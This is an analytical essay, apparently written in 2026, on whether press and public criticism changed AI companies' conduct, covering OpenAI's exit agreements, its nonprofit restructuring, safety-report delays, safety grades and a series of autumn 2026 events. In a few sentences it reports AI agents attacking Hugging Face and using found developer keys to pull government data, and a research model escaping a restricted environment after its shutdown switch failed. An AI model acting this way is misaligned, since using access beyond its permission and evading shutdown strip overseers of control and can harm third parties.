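The White House accord of September 2026 resembles Responsible Care in that an industry made a joint promise after an alarming accident and set no penalty for breaking it. The accord does have deadlines, outside auditors and a government task force, but the auditors currently report to each company's own directors. If they published their findings company by company, the accord would work more like the emissions reports that moved share prices.

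## Whether public exposure has changed what AI companies do

The evidence is a handful of cases in which critics caught a company breaking its word or treating people badly, and the company then changed or didn't. Nobody has publicly exposed a random selection of AI companies and compared them with the rest, as the Italian researchers did with politicians. Companies often revise their policies, so a change that follows a news story may have been coming anyway.

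The case that exposure changed a company's behavior would be convincing if the company changed within days or weeks, and if it or an official who dealt with it admitted that the criticism was the reason. There would also have to be no better explanation, such as a legal deadline or an accident, and the change would have to have lasted after the news coverage ended.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them that if they refused they could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 22 May he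 and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting.

On 23 May, six days after the episode began, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's earned equity and never would. It dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most of the people who had signed it. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson told CNBC (2024).

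Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees another explanation. In a message that leaked to Vox and that Hasnain quotes, he said that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". If so, the company might have fixed the problem without press coverage. But it had not told its former employees in that month, and Kwon himself had signed a letter giving a departing employee 60 days to sign or lose equity. Altman said he had not known about the threat, but Gizmodo reported that he had also signed documents containing it. Vox's story better explains the speed of the change than an internal review that had produced nothing visible.

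As far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, no regulator was forcing the company to act at that point. A whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the agreements became public only in July.

The change has mostly lasted, though at first outsiders struggled to confirm it. OpenAI kept the restriction where the non-disparagement promise was mutual, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it had released "a majority" of past employees. Because the agreements had also barred people from mentioning the restriction, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) proposed a public spreadsheet where former staff could declare that they were free to speak, so that readers could draw conclusions about anyone not listed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a June open letter in which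 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns. But a year later former employees were publicly criticising OpenAI under their own names.

This is the strongest example of public exposure changing what an AI company does, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. OpenAI said it had never used the threat, so it gave up little by withdrawing it. The people harmed were its own staff, whom rivals wanted to hire.

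### Keeping the nonprofit in charge

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In December 2024, while a nonprofit board still controlled the business, the company announced a plan that would have ended that control. It dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025, saying it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California (OpenAI, 2025). Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general, it gave much the same account and accused Elon Musk of a campaign of harassment and misinformation (OpenAI, 2025).

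Twelve days before the reversal, more than 30 experts had published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), opposing the restructuring. Nine of them had worked at OpenAI (Goldman, 2025). The timing alone does not show that the letter caused the reversal. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review on 9 October 2024, almost seven months before the reversal, and had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Her office's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta.

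The two attorneys general had legal power that newspapers lack. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and she could have opposed the restructuring on their behalf. The signatories evidently understood this, because they addressed their letter to her and Bonta.

Still, publicity probably helped to get the officials involved, and the officials then got the change. Jennings opened her review in response to news of the plan. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, says it was one of the forces that pushed Bonta to investigate. The coalition has an incentive to claim credit, but OpenAI's own mention of civic leaders gives the claim some support.

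OpenAI also gave up less than the headlines implied. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Investors failed to end the nonprofit's control, but in the same announcement OpenAI dropped its cap on their returns, one of its oldest commitments.

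### What California's attorney general got in writing

Bonta turned the reversal into a signed agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings secured similar terms. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the terms as concessions won through extensive negotiations. The agreement, by California Attorney General and OpenAI (2025), goes well beyond anything the company had volunteered:

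- The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff make themselves available to Bonta's office every quarter.
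- Within a year, a second director, besides the chair of the safety committee, serves only on the nonprofit's board.

A San Francisco court settles any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone, so it is much harder to abandon than a safety framework. However, the nonprofit keeps its control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board can decide to give them up. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of some changes of this kind and could object, but could not veto them. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics doubted the deal from the start.

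A year later, campaigners published an *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control by the nonprofit "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to restrain. The campaigners also objected to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, because Altman, Brockman and another director held shares in Cerebras.

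They judged OpenAI more harshly on safety, finding that it had removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its preparedness team, which it dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The new wording may not breach the agreement, which protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The loss of the teams matters more, because a committee of part-time directors depends on staff to tell it when to stop a release.

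The campaigners aren't neutral. They write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, so they likely expected to give it a poor grade. In its own review that September, Not for Private Gain (2026) was more careful, noting that much of the relevant information isn't public. OpenAI's first annual report was due soon afterwards. The nonprofit still formally controls the company, but outsiders can't yet tell how often that control has changed a decision.

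### Three smaller corrections in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish one for every significant new model. The press noticed in early April. Google replied that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page document on 16 April, 22 days after the release and two months before general availability.

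Google published sooner than it had said it would, which suggests that the criticism helped. But it had also opened the model to paying developers on 4 April, which made the "experimental" label harder to defend regardless of the press coverage, and it never said that pressure had changed its timetable. Critics said the document lacked detail, and in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments over the delay. If the criticism changed Google's practice, it did so unevenly. The company published a report on Gemini 3 Pro the day it released the model that November, but three months later gave the confusing answers about Deep Think's evaluations.

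xAI's case is weaker. In its draft framework of February 2025 it promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published nothing until 20 August. By then it had another reason to act. On 31 July it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have a framework, and the law behind the code took effect two days later. Three weeks after a legal commitment is a better fit than three months after a watchdog's complaint. xAI had also spent July under heavy criticism because its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler, so publicity of a different kind may have contributed.

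Anthropic's correction was the fastest. After the Midas Project noticed in March 2025 that White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's website, the company reaffirmed them and said almost at once that it would add a section showing how its work matched them, to avoid confusion. Its transparency hub now covers its voluntary commitments. No law was involved, and nobody has suggested a cause other than the Midas Project's discovery. But the correction only required Anthropic to restore text about promises it said it was already keeping.

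### Exposure without a reversal

The weakened pause pledges got far more attention than any web page. In February 2026, *Time* covered Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, and in July the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to undo their changes. In September, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) still reported that Anthropic's pledge had been removed.

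Restoring the pledge would have required much more of Anthropic than restoring a paragraph on its website. The company had also defended its decision in public and agreed with reporters' accounts of what it had done, so there was no embarrassing secret to correct.

Altman's change of position followed the same pattern. Journalists compared his 2025 testimony with his 2023 testimony within days of the hearing, but 13 months later he was still arguing against mandatory approval. OpenAI asked for binding rules in September 2026, 16 months after the hearing, and cited its own models' misbehaviour as the reason. The old quotations perhaps made this second reversal slightly easier, since Altman could return to something he had already said, but they don't explain its timing.

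Forlini reported that OpenAI also stood its ground over the missing risk tiers. A company that disputes the facts can wait for the story to fade, but OpenAI could not do that with the exit agreements once Vox had published the documents.

### Grades over four editions

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times, and these grades seem to be a way to test how public exposure affects the whole industry. The table gives each company's grade, with its score out of 4.3 in brackets.

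| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
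| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The six companies that appear in every edition averaged 1.25 in the first, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. The largest gain came between the first two editions, and the average fell slightly in the latest one.

OpenAI made the largest gain. Hardin (2025) explains in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* that OpenAI overtook Google partly by publishing its whistleblowing policy and giving the institute information. The institute noted at the time that OpenAI had published the policy only after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms, so Vox's story may have contributed more to OpenAI's grade than the index did.

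Max Tegmark, the institute's president, thinks companies have begun to take the grades seriously. He told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that four of the five American companies now answered the survey, and he credited Google with becoming more open about its whistleblowing policy. Tegmark runs the index and would like to think it works, but these are the right things to look for, because a company that publishes a document reviewers asked for gives better evidence of a response than one whose average grade rises.

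The averages alone can't establish a cause, because too much else changed between editions. xAI answered the survey in December 2025 but not seven months later, while Meta did the reverse, and the two companies swapped places in the ranking almost exactly. Meta may have become safer, or reviewers may just have had more to read about it.

The panel also changed, and only four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had served in July 2025. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so a company could lose marks on the new indicators without changing its behavior. Some score changes were also tiny, such as the 0.03-point loss that took OpenAI from a C+ to a C. With seven reviewers and six domains, one reviewer who lowered one grade by a full letter would reduce a company's score by 1 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.024 points.

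Laws changed over the same period, and the institute itself links companies' fuller safety frameworks to approaching deadlines in America and Europe. To separate the effect of grades from the effect of laws, researchers would need to compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones that faced the same laws, but the institute has graded nearly every major AI company.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

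Critics had spent years asking AI companies to let outsiders in, put independent people on their boards and slow down. In the autumn of 2026 the companies did some of all three, in quick succession:

- **July:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI pauses some training.
- **3 August:** Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns in public.
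- **9 September:** Paul Christiano joins the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.
- **12 September:** Amodei calls for a slowdown and offers outside evaluators the access of an employee. Altman agrees to do the same.
- **20 September:** An OpenAI model escapes from a restricted training environment.
- **25 September:** OpenAI pauses training of its latest models.
- **30 November:** Amodei confirms that Anthropic has delayed training its next model.

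OpenAI paused training twice, each time after an accident. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) covers the first pause. The second came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to gather Education Department data, all of which turned out to be public. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

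The disclosure may not have triggered the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its own incident report, tied the pause to the escape five days earlier, when a research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses it could look up. The switch meant to shut the model down failed. That failure is a strong reason for a company to stop, even if it has made no promises.

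It also had legal reasons. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", and California was already investigating. OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain another escape during those inquiries.

**Christiano's appointment.** OpenAI was already required to fill the seat Christiano took, though his appointment looks like a concession to critics. He once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models and is among the best-known people in the field. The October 2025 agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and he joined about seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had appointed two finance executives in July but put both on both boards, so neither filled the seat. The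 *OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment closer to a public relations move.

The deadline explains why OpenAI filled the seat, but not why it chose a person who thinks the industry is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The uproar over Hugging Face is a reasonable explanation for that choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices. He says people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which would also be a good standard for judging his own committee.

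**Outside evaluators.** The cause is least clear here. Altman had recommended independent audits in 2023, and Anthropic had already committed to some outside auditing before the summer. But neither Altman nor Amodei presented the September offer as fulfilling an old promise. Amodei cited the speed of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons.

Coxon resigned four days before Amodei published his essay. He accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build superintelligent systems, and the news was carried nationally in the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The resignation set off a flood of messages inside Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied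 publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Managers have to respond when a senior employee agrees with a colleague who has just quit in protest. But Amodei had probably been working on such a detailed plan for more than four days, so the resignation more likely affected when he published than what he proposed.

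Staff pressure continued. VandeHei and Allen report that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that Amodei confirmed some of this. This pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's training delay, along with the security work Amodei cited.

The elections and the planned share sales could explain why the companies talked so much about caution, though a pause also costs money. According to an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News, the companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to advertise their own safety efforts, and an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the training pause when asked about the company's motives. A company can stop training out of fear and then also use the pause in its publicity.

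Past promises are the weakest of these explanations. If embarrassment over broken promises had driven the changes, the companies would have gone back and kept those promises instead of making new ones. Anthropic would have restored its duty to stop, and OpenAI would have shown what happened to the fifth of its computing power that it promised to safety research.

The old statements mattered in one indirect way. The California Attorney General is using OpenAI's assurances of constant oversight against the company and its nonprofit parent, to argue that OpenAI misled people as well as endangering them.

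### The verdicts together

"Exposure" in the table means publicity about a broken promise, a reversal or bad treatment of staff. The last three rows measure time from July 2026, when the Hugging Face attack became public.

| Case | Time to change | Did the company admit the cause? | Strongest rival explanation | Did it last? | Did publicity cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 6 days | Largely; it apologised | An internal review a month earlier | Mostly | Very probably |
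| OpenAI's nonprofit control | 12 days after the open letter | Yes; it named civic leaders and two attorneys general | The attorneys general's legal powers | On paper | Indirectly, by helping to bring in officials |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report | About 2 weeks | No | Wider release of the model | Unevenly | Probably hastened it |
| xAI's framework | About 3 months | No | The EU's code of practice | Yes, though xAI soon disputed how it applied | Probably not much |
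| Anthropic's White House page | Days at most | Partly; it wanted to avoid confusion | None strong | Yes | Yes, but the change was small |
| Pause pledges | No reversal | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | No effect visible |
| Altman's 2025 position | 16 months | No; it cited incidents | Escapes by OpenAI's models | Too early to tell | Probably not |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Days, then 2 months | It cited safeguards and an escape | The accidents themselves, and legal inquiries | Temporary by design | Old promises played little part |
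| Christiano's appointment | 7 weeks | No | A deadline in the 2025 agreements | Too early to tell | Perhaps the choice of person |
| Outside evaluators | 7 to 8 weeks | Amodei cited the attack and the pace of progress | Staff pressure; share sales | Too early to tell | Old promises played little part |

Publicity alone has most clearly succeeded in getting companies to make easy changes: a contract clause, a web page and a report that Google had already said it would write. The one difficult structural change came when officials could have gone to court.

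### Measured reactions from customers, staff and investors

Public exposure is supposed to change a company's behavior by leading customers to stop buying from it, employees to stop working for it, or investors to stop funding it. Very little data links any of these decisions to a broken AI safety promise.

The best figures on how customers react come from a related dispute. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, hours after the government had cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits. The next day Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Claude went to the top of Apple's download chart. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance.

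Customers and the company both reacted quickly, and the episode shows that some customers will leave over a company's principles. But a one-day jump in uninstalls is weak evidence of how many people stayed away. Those customers were also reacting to surveillance and war, which are easier to picture than a clause in a safety framework. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge the same week, yet new users still joined to reward it for standing firm, either because they didn't know about the change or because it didn't bother them.

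Anthropic's sales growth gives it no financial reason to regret dropping the pledge in February 2026. Its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year at the time, and by the third quarter it was taking in more than that every three months. Growth that fast could still hide a fair number of customers who left in protest.

Investors have given no clear sign of minding either. After OpenAI decided to keep its nonprofit in charge, Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company, so they could tolerate a kept promise as well as a dropped one. Nobody appears to have measured how a frontier developer's share price responds to a broken safety promise, and until 2026 neither Anthropic nor xAI's parent had publicly traded shares.

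The evidence about staff consists of individual names, such as Coxon's and those on the open letters. No one has published a count of how many people have left or turned down a job because a company went back on its word, though the companies could compile one from their exit interviews. Pollsters often ask Americans whether they fear AI but seldom ask whether they know that a particular company dropped a particular promise. Until they do, it is impossible to say whether the public has forgiven the broken pledges or never heard of them.
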